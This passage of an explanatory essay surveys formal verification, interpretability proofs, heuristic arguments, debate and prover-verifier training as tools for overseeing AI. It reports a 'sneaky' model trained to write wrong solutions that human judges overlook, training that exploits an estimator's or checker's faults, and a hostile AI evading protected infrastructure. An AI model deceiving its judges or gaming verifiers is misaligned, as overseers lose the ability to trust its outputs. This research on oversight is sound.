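The cubic proof costs about four million times less. It relies on the fact that attention adds up a separate contribution from each number. Take the list 10, 20, 50, 30 and compare the score of the right answer, 50, with the score of some wrong answer. Suppose the four numbers contribute −2, −3, +8 and −1 to the difference. The total is 2, so 50 wins. The simpler lists 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30 have totals of 3 and 1, and 2 is their average. If the model gets both simpler lists right, it must get the mixed list right too. (Attention also divides by the sum of the weights, but this cannot change the sign.)

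The proof therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The number of such combinations grows with the cube of the number of possible values, hence the name. For each combination, the proof assumes the least favourable order, so it misses some lists that the model gets right, and the bound drops to 0.953.

To take even less computation, the sub-cubic proofs must avoid checking every combination of three numbers. They use the finding that small numbers receive little attention whatever the last number is. Such a proof assumes a single worst case for what the model copies, and applies it to all numbers sufficiently far below the largest. It also assumes the worst case for the direct path, without checking which last number causes it. The proof may therefore count several worst cases against the model at once, even though no actual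 list combines them.

Rearranging the terms before minimising them recovers some of this loss. Suppose y is 0 or 1, z is between 0 and 1, and the proof needs the minimum of 10y + (z − 10y). The sum equals z, so its minimum is 0. Minimising the two parts separately gives 0 + (−10) = −10, because the first part is lowest at y = 0 and the second at y = 1. For each y, the second part averages 0.5 − 10y over z. Moving this average into the first part leaves 0.5 there and z − 0.5 in the second, and their separate minima add up to the correct answer, 0. Without this step, the sub-cubic bound falls from 0.702 to 0.349 with about the same amount of computation.

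One of the weakest strategies simplified the direct path and bounded the resulting error crudely. Its bound was valid but guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0000034, or correct answers on about 57 of the 16.8 million lists.

Shorter proofs matter more as the lists grow. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average.

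Proofs that used more of the explanation were shorter but generally gave weaker bounds. Among proofs of similar length, bounds were tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely. In the clearest case, a measure of this fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds. The bound can therefore help to grade an explanation. But the task is tiny, and Gross and colleagues say the proofs taught them nothing qualitatively new about the models. Their theorems also assume exact arithmetic, and they leave the difference from floating-point arithmetic to future work.

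*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used compact proofs to test explanations of the networks behind the contradictory accounts. These networks learn to combine two elements of a group, such as two ways of rearranging the same objects. The paper's own explanation led to good bounds for a large fraction of the models. Many of the models without a bound did not work as the explanation described, so the failed proofs were valid evidence of a problem with the explanation.

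### Circuits that hold over a region

Much interpretability work makes the more limited claim that a subset of a network's components, called a circuit, produces some behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing the outputs of all other components (patching) and checking on sample inputs that the network's answers stay the same.

A circuit that matches a network on sampled inputs can differ from it on nearby ones. Suppose a network computes x + ReLU(x − 1), and a proposed circuit replaces the ReLU's output with 0, so that it computes x. The two agree exactly at 0.6, 0.8 and 1, but differ by 0.5 at 1.5.

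Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to check a circuit over a whole region of inputs. They call the circuit input-robust if its output stays within a chosen tolerance of the network's output for every input in the region. Verifiers normally analyse one network, so the researchers join the original network and a copy of the circuit into a doubled network with a shared input. The verifier then bounds the difference between the two outputs. In the example, the difference is ReLU(x − 1), which reaches 0.5 for inputs between 0.5 and 1.5, so the circuit is not input-robust at a tolerance of 0.1.

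The choice of 0 for the missing ReLU was also arbitrary. A patching-robust circuit must give nearly the same answer as the network on certain reference inputs, whichever values the omitted components take from those they could have on inputs in the region. Here the ReLU's output ranges from 0 to 0.5, so at x = 0.8 the patched circuit can return anything from 0.8 to 1.3, while the network returns 0.8. To check this property, the doubled network takes a reference input for the circuit and a separate input that goes through the full network to produce the patched values. A larger query can check both kinds of robustness at once.

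To find a small circuit, the method starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, with a proof for each removal, much as VeriX frees pixels.

"Small" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components that compute

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = 0.

The network combines all six components with ⊕ ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The repeated components cancel, leaving x₂.

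| Kind of minimal circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is essential | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The locally minimal circuit still contains two useless components, v₂ and v₃, which cancel each other and so must be removed together. This cannot happen if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. In that case, if a circuit still works without a group of components, it also works without any one of them, because putting the others back cannot break it. Local minimality is a stronger guarantee than quasi-minimality, but it takes more checks. The number of checks can grow with the square of the number of components for a locally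 minimal circuit, whereas it grows with the logarithm of the number of components for a quasi-minimal one.

In experiments on standard image classifiers, with α,β-CROWN as the verifier, the certified circuits matched the network throughout the region. Circuits chosen by sampling stopped matching it even under infinitesimal changes to the input. This difference is partly due to selection, because the certification method rejects any circuit that fails this test, while sampling methods never apply it. The results still show that agreement on samples is poor evidence of agreement around them. Certifying a circuit does not prove that a researcher has correctly described what its components mean.

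### How small errors compound

Both kinds of proof become much harder in deeper networks, where an error in the description of one layer affects all later layers. Gross and colleagues met the same difficulty within a single layer. The attention scores in their models come from multiplying four matrices, and the product is very close to one simple pattern. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the four leftover parts combine in the worst possible way, the error bound became orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

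They call these leftovers "structureless" because they look like noise. Noise rarely lines up in the most harmful way, but a proof cannot rely on this without justification.

The same thing happens across layers. Suppose an explanation gets each layer's output wrong by at most 0.01, and each layer can enlarge an existing difference by at most a factor L, known as its Lipschitz constant. The worst-case error after n layers is then

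eₙ = L·eₙ₋₁ + 0.01, with e₀ = 0.

| Layers | Worst case, L = 1 | Worst case, L = 2 | Typical size if errors are unrelated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 10.23 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 10,486 | 0.04 |

Multiplying out the layers exactly would avoid the problem but lose the savings that the explanation was supposed to bring. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short, human-understandable explanation of why the errors don't build up.

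### Reaching larger language models

Another obstacle is that researchers have had to write the proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to automate this in principle with a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a network trained to describe the activity in many layers of a model using one shared list of features, which are patterns that ideally have a recognisable meaning. The proof compares the model with the crosscoder's description layer by layer, and the error follows the same kind of recurrence as above.

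The main experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The resulting bounds are informative for single MLP layers (layers of ordinary neurons, which alternate with attention layers in a transformer) but not for the whole model.

Much of the error in an MLP layer arises because several features act on the same neuron, while the proof treats features one at a time. On average, the strongest feature accounted for 30% of the total feature strength at a neuron. An extra penalty during training raised this to 60% and left the crosscoder's description almost as accurate. The paper also uses this error term to find groups of related features, so a proof too weak to guarantee the model's performance can still supply a useful heuristic.

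Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, obtained proofs about larger models by checking one layer at a time. They studied sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of active features, and transcoders, which use such features to approximate an MLP. Researchers often base their explanations on these replacement networks, so it matters how closely the replacements match the model.

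Replacing a single word with a synonym often changed which of the autoencoder's features were strongest. In the worst layer of GPT-2, only about eight or nine of the 20 strongest features stayed in the top 20.

To bound the mismatch, Ladner and Althoff give a verifier a network that computes the difference between the model's layer and its replacement. They then search for the smallest δ for which the verifier can prove that corresponding entries of the two outputs differ by at most δ. The true maximum lies between the largest difference an attack finds and this δ. In GPT-2, the mismatch grew in later layers. The attacks also found larger differences there, so loose bounds were not the only cause.

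Retraining the autoencoder for one GPT-2 layer with a penalty on the verifier's bound reduced the proved mismatch by about 90%. Even so, the verifier could guarantee for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would stay in the top 20. Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its prediction of the next word or word fragment in 21% of cases when one word was replaced with a synonym.

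Most of these results concern GPT-2, but Ladner and Althoff also verified replacements for layers of four larger models, including Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. The guarantee covers only the activity patterns the verifier considers. Current verifiers cannot carry a set of input texts accurately through all the layers, so Ladner and Althoff ran sample texts through the model and used the smallest convex region containing the resulting patterns. They proved the bound for every point in that region, but a text outside the sample may produce a pattern outside the region.

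Linking the layers into one proof would require each block's possible outputs to fit inside the region assumed for the next block. At the GPT-2 layer that Ladner and Althoff retrained, the region was still about five times too small. They suggest tighter bounds, larger regions and retraining the model itself, but have not yet completed such a proof.

### What BlockCert certifies

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) reports certificates for transformer blocks, each consisting of an attention layer and an MLP, in models with up to three billion parameters. These certificates are mostly records of measurements. BlockCert writes out a replacement for each block in a simple, explicit format, runs the original and the replacement on some prompts, and records how closely they agree.

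In all the experiments, the replacement used the original block's weights, so the differences came only from how the two programs carry out the same calculation. Close agreement therefore confirms that the new format reproduces the block, but not that anyone has simplified or understood it.

A certificate lists the prompts, the errors and digital fingerprints of the files, so anyone can repeat the run and check the figures. To pass, the replacement must match the original to within 0.01 on at least 94% of the tokens (words or word fragments) and have little effect on the model's prediction error. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the standard test had four prompts with 90 tokens in total, and the harder test had ten prompts with 251. Andric states that the certificates give no guarantee about other inputs.

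BlockCert also includes a theorem, checked in Lean, about how errors in successive blocks combine. The theorem applies only if every replacement is accurate to within a known error on all inputs and no block enlarges differences by more than a known factor.

| Part of the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| How block errors combine | Proof in Lean |
| How much five of TinyLlama's MLPs can enlarge a difference | Verifier's bound, within a ball of radius 1 |
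| How much attention can enlarge a difference | Calculation from the weights |
| Accuracy of each replacement block | Measurements on the prompts |
| Equal prediction quality of the rebuilt model | Measurements on ten prompts |

The calculated factors range from about 160,000 to 600,000 across the five blocks. Even if TinyLlama's other 17 blocks did not enlarge the error, an error of 0.002 in the first block could grow to about 6 × 10¹⁸ by the end. The largest error Andric measured when running the rebuilt model was 2.13.

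The theorem therefore adds little in practice. One can measure the final error directly on the tested prompts, and nobody has shown that the replacements meet the theorem's accuracy condition on other prompts.

BlockCert can also document a change to a model. Andric reduced the output of one TinyLlama MLP to about a third and tested the model on 12 harmful requests and 12 harmless ones. According to an automatic check for certain phrases, refusals of harmful requests rose from none to three, and the model still answered the harmless ones. The certificate makes this result easy to reproduce, but it does not predict how the model would respond to other harmful requests.

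### Heuristic arguments

If worst-case assumptions are too pessimistic for a useful proof, one response is to stop requiring a proof. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, proposes using heuristic arguments instead. These estimate a quantity from a network's structure by making simplifying assumptions, such as that two parts of a calculation are unrelated. If someone later points out a connection between those parts, the estimate changes.

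ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a model's output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, so if they are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately, while observing a catastrophe directly would take around 10¹⁸ samples.

A proof that used only the three separate probabilities could not rule out that the conditions always occur together, so its best upper bound on the risk would be one in a million. Assuming independence gives an estimate of one in 10^18, which is a trillion times too low if the conditions do always occur together.

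A poor explanation is more dangerous in an estimate than in a compact proof, where it only weakens the bound. If the explanation leaves out an important connection, the estimate can be far too low, so the explanation affects what people accept.

ARC requires its estimates to be "mechanistic", a term it has not formally defined. Roughly, the estimator may not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for a network's average output over 2ⁿ inputs, but the network outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs that the estimator tries. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because it has found no structural reason for the other outputs to differ from 0. To conclude that the average is 1, it needs an explanation of why the network always returns 1.

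This rule prevents a model from looking safe merely because it behaved well on the samples, but it can also produce a terrible estimate when the explanation is missing. ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a good enough explanation always exists. It should take up no more space than the network's weights, up to a constant factor, and allow a mechanistic estimator to do at least as well as sampling. With time for about 1/ε² runs of the network, the estimator's squared error should be at most

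ε² × (variance of the network's output).

An explanation could satisfy this trivially by stating the answer. ARC therefore requires the estimator's error to be small on average over a random choice from many related questions about the same network. The explanation does not have to make sense to people, and ARC expects it may be as large and as hard to read as the network. A stronger version of the conjecture requires an algorithm that finds the explanation in about the time it takes to train the network.

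The results so far mostly concern random mathematical objects. In 2025, ARC found mechanistic methods that are competitive with sampling for several such problems, including estimating the probability that a random logic formula is true. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) extends this work to neural networks with random weights. Its method, cumulant propagation, starts from a known distribution of inputs and calculates statistics of each layer's activity, such as the mean and variance, from those of the layer before. The paper's theorem guarantees a good estimate on average over random weights, as the layers become very wide, but not for any particular network. Training also makes weights far from random.

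ARC has since launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve these estimates for random networks. For trained networks, the talk *Low probability estimation* reports some earlier experimental evidence that methods using a model's internals beat simple sampling at estimating how often rare outputs occur.

ARC still has to describe the structure that training adds to a model and feed it into the estimator. An ARC researcher writes that the organisation does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Finding the structure after training might be impossible if someone had deliberately scrambled the model's weights, so ARC plans to record it during training.

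*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* discusses how to choose which explanations to keep during a search. It gives a reason for optimism, which is that training already involves a similar choice, for example between memorising separately that apples and pears fall and learning one rule that covers both. But progress in training can be measured by how well the model predicts the data, and nobody has yet found a comparable score for explanations.

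ARC's longer-term plan is to train models to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe. Training could lower the estimate by making the model safer, but also by exploiting the estimator's mistakes, as it could with a verifier whose slopes are unrestricted. The plan therefore needs an estimator that stays accurate on models trained against it, and the results for random weights do not cover such models.

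## Whether the arrangement can help oversee large models

People who want to oversee an advanced AI system could use proofs in two ways. They could prove something about the model's weights, for example that no prompt makes it explain how to build a weapon. Such a proof would cover every answer the model could give. Or they could check what the model produces, such as a program, a mathematical proof or a plan. The model is then the untrusted heuristic, and its size doesn't affect the checker's work. If a model with a trillion weights writes a 200-line program, the checker only has to process those lines and their proof. But the result covers only that program, not what the model does next.

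### Five premises

The argument that stronger search will make such oversight practical needs five premises:

1. People can state the property they want as a formal specification.
2. If the system has the property, there is a certificate for it that is short enough to check.
3. A search can find that certificate.
4. The certificate covers the system that actually runs.
5. The checker rejects every false certificate, even when the search is good at finding the checker's faults.

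Better heuristics help most with finding certificates. They can also shorten certificates, as a good splitting rule does by leaving fewer cases to close, but they cannot make one shorter than the shortest possible proof. They do not settle whether the specification expresses what people want, or whether the running system matches the one in the proof. The checker also has to be more robust, because better heuristics are more likely to expose its faults, as AI did with Lean's kernel.

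Suppose 20 of 100 specifications misstate what their writers want. A weak search proves 10 of the 100, and a strong one proves 90. If misstated specifications are as easy to prove as the others, the number of misleading proofs rises from 2 to 18, while their share stays at 20%.

### Proofs about a model's weights

VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, is among the largest networks for which verifiers have proved that the whole network meets a specification. The verification competition added it in 2022, with specifications about small changes to the pixels of a photograph. The network applies about 13.5 million ReLUs to each photograph, so a proof is realistic only if the changes are small enough to keep nearly every ReLU in a single state.

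The kind of layer can matter more than the number of weights. The competition's vision transformers have only about 70,000 weights each, yet α,β-CROWN neither proved nor refuted many of the properties it was asked to check on them. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and linear bounds are looser on such products than on a ReLU.

| System | Weights | Inputs in question | Specification |
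|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu network | 13,000 | Ranges of five measurements | Never give certain advice |
| Competition vision transformer | 70,000 | Small changes to one small picture | Keep the same label |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | Small changes to one photograph | Keep the same label |
| Large language model | About 1 trillion | Any text of up to 100,000 tokens or more | No agreed formal statement |

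The last row describes models such as Kimi K2, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published in 2025. Kimi K2 has about 7,000 times as many weights as VGG-16. Ladner and Althoff's proofs apply to models with billions of weights, but each proof only compares a single layer with a replacement, so it establishes nothing about the model's answers.

Text also has no natural region of inputs for a verifier to check. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Changing a pixel slightly leaves a picture looking the same, but a word can't be changed that slightly, and replacing "do" with "don't" reverses an instruction.

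The safeNLP benchmark avoids this problem by using numbers in place of words. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small classifier receives 30 numbers derived from that list. The verifier examines a box around those 30 numbers. A proof covers every point in the box but not the language model, and someone still has to show that the rewordings of interest fall inside the box. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between the real problem and its numerical version the embedding gap.

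Writing the specification is harder still. Cordeiro and colleagues sort verified properties into three categories. Geometric properties, such as robustness, concern inputs near known examples. Hyper-properties, such as global robustness, concern any input. Domain-specific properties, such as the rules for ACAS Xu, come from the application. A rule against deceiving users would be domain-specific. The engineers behind ACAS Xu could write their rules as ranges of distance and speed, but nobody knows how to write "deceives the user" as a condition on the scores that a model gives to tokens.

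One could use a second network to score text for deception, and try to prove that the model never produces text with a high score. That specification is formal, but it is defined by the second network's scores, so it is wrong wherever they are wrong. The proof would also have to cover a whole answer, and a 500-token answer takes 500 runs of the model, each of which receives the tokens chosen so far.

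Compact proofs might shorten the certificates, but nobody has yet produced a useful one for a trained language model as a whole. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, suggests replacing the network instead. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a network that learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted the network's algorithm as Python code, and a Dafny proof then showed that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from training. People could then run the code and discard the network.

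Tegmark calls this a toy example. *Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud et al., 2024) reports that such a method found working programs for 32 of 62 small algorithmic tasks. People can already write programs for tasks like these. It is an open question whether a language model's skill at answering letters or diagnosing faults can also be reduced to a program short enough to verify.

### Proofs about what a model produces

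Checking a model's output avoids most of these difficulties, because the output can be an ordinary program. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models, and would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code without one.

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem reported a large test of this idea. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes widely used software. Each OSS-Fuzz library comes with small test programs, called entry points, which feed the fuzzer's data to the library's functions.

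The project turned those tests into theorems. A fuzzer runs an entry point on as many inputs as time allows. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorem is that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked them.

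The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) come to about 750,000 lines per entry point, and the work took a few weeks. The verification of seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, took 20 person-years, but the two guarantees are very different. The seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what a detailed specification requires, while the theorems about the libraries would also hold for an image library that returned a blank picture for every file.

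Claude found bugs in some of the libraries and patched them before proving the theorem. A patch that made a library reject every file would also satisfy the theorem, so someone has to check separately that the patched library still works.

The theorems also apply to a particular setting:

- The entry point is a single-threaded program, compiled for RISC-V processors, that contains all the library code it uses.
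- It runs on a mathematical model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory.
- The guarantee covers the functions that the entry point calls, in the way it calls them.

Most servers and phones use x86 or ARM processors, where the same library is a different compiled program. The proof does not automatically apply to that program, because another compiler could introduce a bug. Even on RISC-V, a program with several threads could cause memory errors that the theorem does not cover.

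Other groups have started verifying compiled programs for more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published proof to cover the whole run of a Linux program on 64-bit x86, including the standard C library. Proving properties of the compiled program removes the need to trust the compiler, although x86 is harder to model than RISC-V.

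For ARM, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of libsignal, the reference code for the Signal messaging protocol. One property is forward secrecy, which protects past messages if someone later steals the current keys. A human-guided agent wrote the specifications, and a team of AI provers worked without supervision. The theorems are about unmodified code, but EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that they cover a test program for one-to-one conversations, not all of libsignal.

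Chaudhuri and colleagues report about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics that people have to trust. Because the checker verifies the proof, people only need to read the 26,000 lines, which reduces the reading by a factor of 250. At 100 lines an hour, that would still take a careful reader more than six working weeks.

### When AI also writes the specification

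A language model can write specifications too, but no program can check them the way a kernel checks a proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects evidence of what goes wrong. In one study, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of the translations as well formed, but only 60.5% expressed the original statement faithfully. If Lean accepted all the faithful ones, about a third of the accepted translations were unfaithful.

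One example starts from the deliberately false statement "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51". The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. An AI model translated the statement into Lean with x as a natural number. Because no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, the false statement became a provable theorem. The study behind the example found such silent changes in every specially trained translator it tested, most often in those that were best at translating correct statements.

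The model's description of a program can also be wrong. Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the program Etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping several computers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the description from the original Raft paper. This description passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the program.

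Running the description and the program on the same inputs and comparing the results takes little effort and catches some mistakes, but it does not prove that the two agree. Tolmach and Klaus prefer a translator that follows fixed rules, because people can prove it correct, and repairing one rule corrects every translation that uses it. The verification work on the libraries and libsignal avoided this problem by using compiled code and a formal description of the processor.

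For some tasks, a program can derive the specification from existing code. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that takes Rocq code and generates a theorem that any correct Lean translation must satisfy. AI models then write the translation and the proof. Theorem argues that this makes oversight scale, because one person can write a generator that works for any number of programs, and much new code only needs to preserve what the old code did. The approach works less well for code that should do something new.

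### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro make the most ambitious case for proofs. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), they argue that mathematical proof is the only reliable way to control AI that is more capable than people. They propose computers whose hardware blocks any code that lacks a proof of compliance. In the 2024 talk, Tegmark also proposes banning artificial general intelligence (AGI) unless its developer can give at least a quantitative bound on the risk, much as countries require evidence about a drug's side effects before it can be sold.

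*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out a broader framework with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as an upper limit on the chance of harm. The paper grades possible versions of each component from weak to strong.

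Komendantskaya gives an example small enough to work through, in which a neural network controls a car that follows another. The proof has three lemmas. The first says that the network brakes when it should, the second that this remains true once other code has scaled the sensor readings and the network's output, and the third that a car that brakes in this way never hits the one in front. If the gap is closing at speed v and the car can brake at rate B, it needs a gap of more than

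v² / (2B).

At 20 metres per second, with B = 5 metres per second squared, this is 40 metres, so a car with a gap of 50 metres stops closing in with 10 metres to spare. On a wet road where braking is only 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 67 metres, so it hits the car in front at 10 metres per second. All three lemmas are still true, but the world model's value for B was too high for the wet road.

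Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) makes a general version of this objection. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even if they did, no system could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees about AI in the real world. Engineers have understood such limits for decades, and Dickson finds it puzzling that advocates of provable safety mostly dismiss them.

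A world model may include uncertainty, for example by giving a probability for each road condition, but this helps only as far as the probabilities are right. If a proof limits the risk to one in a million when the world model is right, and there is a one in a hundred chance that the model is badly wrong, the overall risk can only be limited to about one in a hundred. Lowering that limit would take better measurements of roads and brakes rather than a better prover.

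In reply, Omohundro accepts most of Dickson's specific points but disagrees about what follows from them, arguing that known physics already covers everything in ordinary experience and that engineers have formal models for fluids, materials and machines. Another commenter objects that nobody has ever derived how water freezes from basic physics without using observations of water at many stages. That commenter thinks engineers rely on approximations for particular situations and generous safety margins, and that this gap between basic physics and engineering practice is fatal to formal verification of the physical world.

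Omohundro also argues that people can design systems to be verifiable instead of having to verify arbitrary ones. This is a good answer to worst-case results. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports ongoing work that proves even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" NP-complete. But verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, and verifiers still answer thousands of questions about them.

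Another commenter raises the problem of specifying harm to other systems, which design does not solve. A proof can establish that a program never overflows its own buffers, but it is much harder to prove that the program never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database, because the specification would have to describe every system the program might contact, including its undiscovered faults. The commenter expects biology to be harder still, for example in proving that a piece of synthetic DNA poses no indirect threat to people.

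Omohundro answers such doubts by describing a narrower aim than the original proposal may suggest. He wants to protect infrastructure, including software, cryptography and the hardware that AI runs on, and to let trusted systems use an untrusted AI's designs once a checker has accepted the designs' proofs. One commenter replies that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure elsewhere, so protecting existing systems would be a partial solution at best. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly supports using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety.

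Results since 2024 support Omohundro's view that AI would become much better at finding proofs, which Dickson did not deny. The reply cites expectations that AI would prove theorems at the level of a person with a PhD by 2026, and AI has since written formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and of the security properties described above. Tegmark is also pursuing such proofs through a foundation whose Signal Shot project includes proofs about Signal's protocols. All of these results are about mathematics and software, where people can write down the rules completely. They give no new reason to think that people can model biology or human behaviour accurately enough for a guarantee.

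### Debate and prover-verifier training

If nobody can write a specification, a person or a weaker AI model may have to judge the output. Debate and prover-verifier training both try to make that judgment easier. As in proof checking, a strong but untrusted system does most of the reasoning and a weaker one decides whether to accept the result. Unlike a sound proof checker, however, the judge can be wrong.

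*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Suppose one system claims that a million numbers add up to 5,000,000. The judge can't add them all, so the first system has to state the total of each half, and the second picks the half whose total it disputes. They repeat this with the chosen half until, after about 20 rounds, a single number is left, which the judge looks up. If the original total is false and the totals of the two halves add up to it, at least one of those totals is false too. An opponent that always picks a half with a false total will therefore expose the false claim, and the judge only has to check about 20 sums of two numbers and look up one number.

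Irving and colleagues prove that with optimal play, debate lets a polynomial-time judge settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. A judge who reads only one system's argument can settle the questions in NP, which most computer scientists believe is much smaller.

The theorem assumes that both systems play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistake about the last step. Suppose the claim in the example contains only one false number, and the opponent can't tell which half is wrong and picks at random. The chance of reaching the false number in 20 rounds is about one in a million, so the judge would almost always accept a false total. A sound checker does not depend on an opponent, because it accepts a proof only after checking every step.

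Later theorems weaken the assumption of perfect play. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, gives rules under which an honest system needs only polynomial computation to win, even against a dishonest one with exponentially more. It assumes that the honest system can carry out a step-by-step procedure that gives the right answer with occasional questions to a person. The same researchers' *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) deals with arguments whose flaw is too hard to locate. Its guarantee needs a stability condition, roughly that the answer must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities given to individual steps.

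In experiments, debate has helped judges who know less than the debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), judges answered questions about stories they could not read. The debaters could quote from the stories, and a program checked that the quotations were genuine. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly with debate and 60% without help, while AI judges scored 76% and 48%. The improvement is large, but a judge who is wrong 12% of the time is far less reliable than a proof checker, and training against that judge could increase the error rate.

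Prover-verifier training tries to teach a strong model to give answers that a weaker one can check. Anil and colleagues (2021) prove, in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, that under suitable rules the equilibrium of this training game has a verifier that accepts the right answers and cannot be fooled. The result assumes that training reaches the equilibrium and that such a verifier is among those training could produce, neither of which is certain for real networks.

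Kirchner and colleagues (2024) tried this with language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. A small model learned to judge solutions to school mathematics problems. A larger model earned rewards for writing convincing solutions, correct ones in its helpful role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. As training went on, people with limited time judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately. The sneaky model had learned to make mistakes that people overlook, much as a prover finds faults in a kernel. The method also needed known answers, which are unavailable for the questions where people most need help.

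### A code change that is safe and wrong

Suppose a company stores all its customers' messages in one array of N records, and a manager asks an AI agent to speed up the export of a customer's messages. The existing code scans the whole array and copies every record that belongs to the customer. The agent notices that each customer's messages are usually next to each other. Its new version looks up a starting position s and a number n, reduces n to 1,000 if it is larger, and copies n consecutive records starting at s into a buffer with room for 1,000.

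Memory safety requires every read to stay inside the array and every write to stay inside the buffer. With positions counted from zero, this means that

s ≥ 0, s + n ≤ N and 0 ≤ n ≤ 1,000.

The agent's code checks the lookup's results against the first two conditions and rejects a negative n. Reducing n satisfies the upper limit. The proof is short and holds for every array, and any sound checker will accept it.

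But a customer with 1,200 messages now receives only 1,000 of them. A customer whose messages are scattered among other people's receives some of those people's messages, which is a serious breach of privacy. Neither fault breaks memory safety or crashes the program. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs, meaning that the software conflicts with the implicit rules for how it should work. It explains that these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A stronger prover would not find them either, because the theorem it has to prove is true.

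The company could set a stricter requirement by using the old code as the specification, as in Theorem's translation work. The new export would then have to return the same records as the old one for every array and every customer. The agent's version could not be proved to meet this specification, and a search for counterexamples would quickly find an array with 1,001 messages from one customer.

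Even this leaves out part of what the manager wants. If the old export wrongly included messages that the customer had deleted, the new one would have to include them too. An export that stopped everyone else from using the database for a minute would still return the right records, and might be faster. The manager would object to both but mentioned neither in the request.

A second AI model could look for such conflicts. If it reports that a customer with 1,200 messages loses 200, the manager can run the export to check. There may still be a fault even if the model reports nothing, as after any failed attack. Anthropic tested four ways of using language models to find logic bugs and found the simplest worked best.

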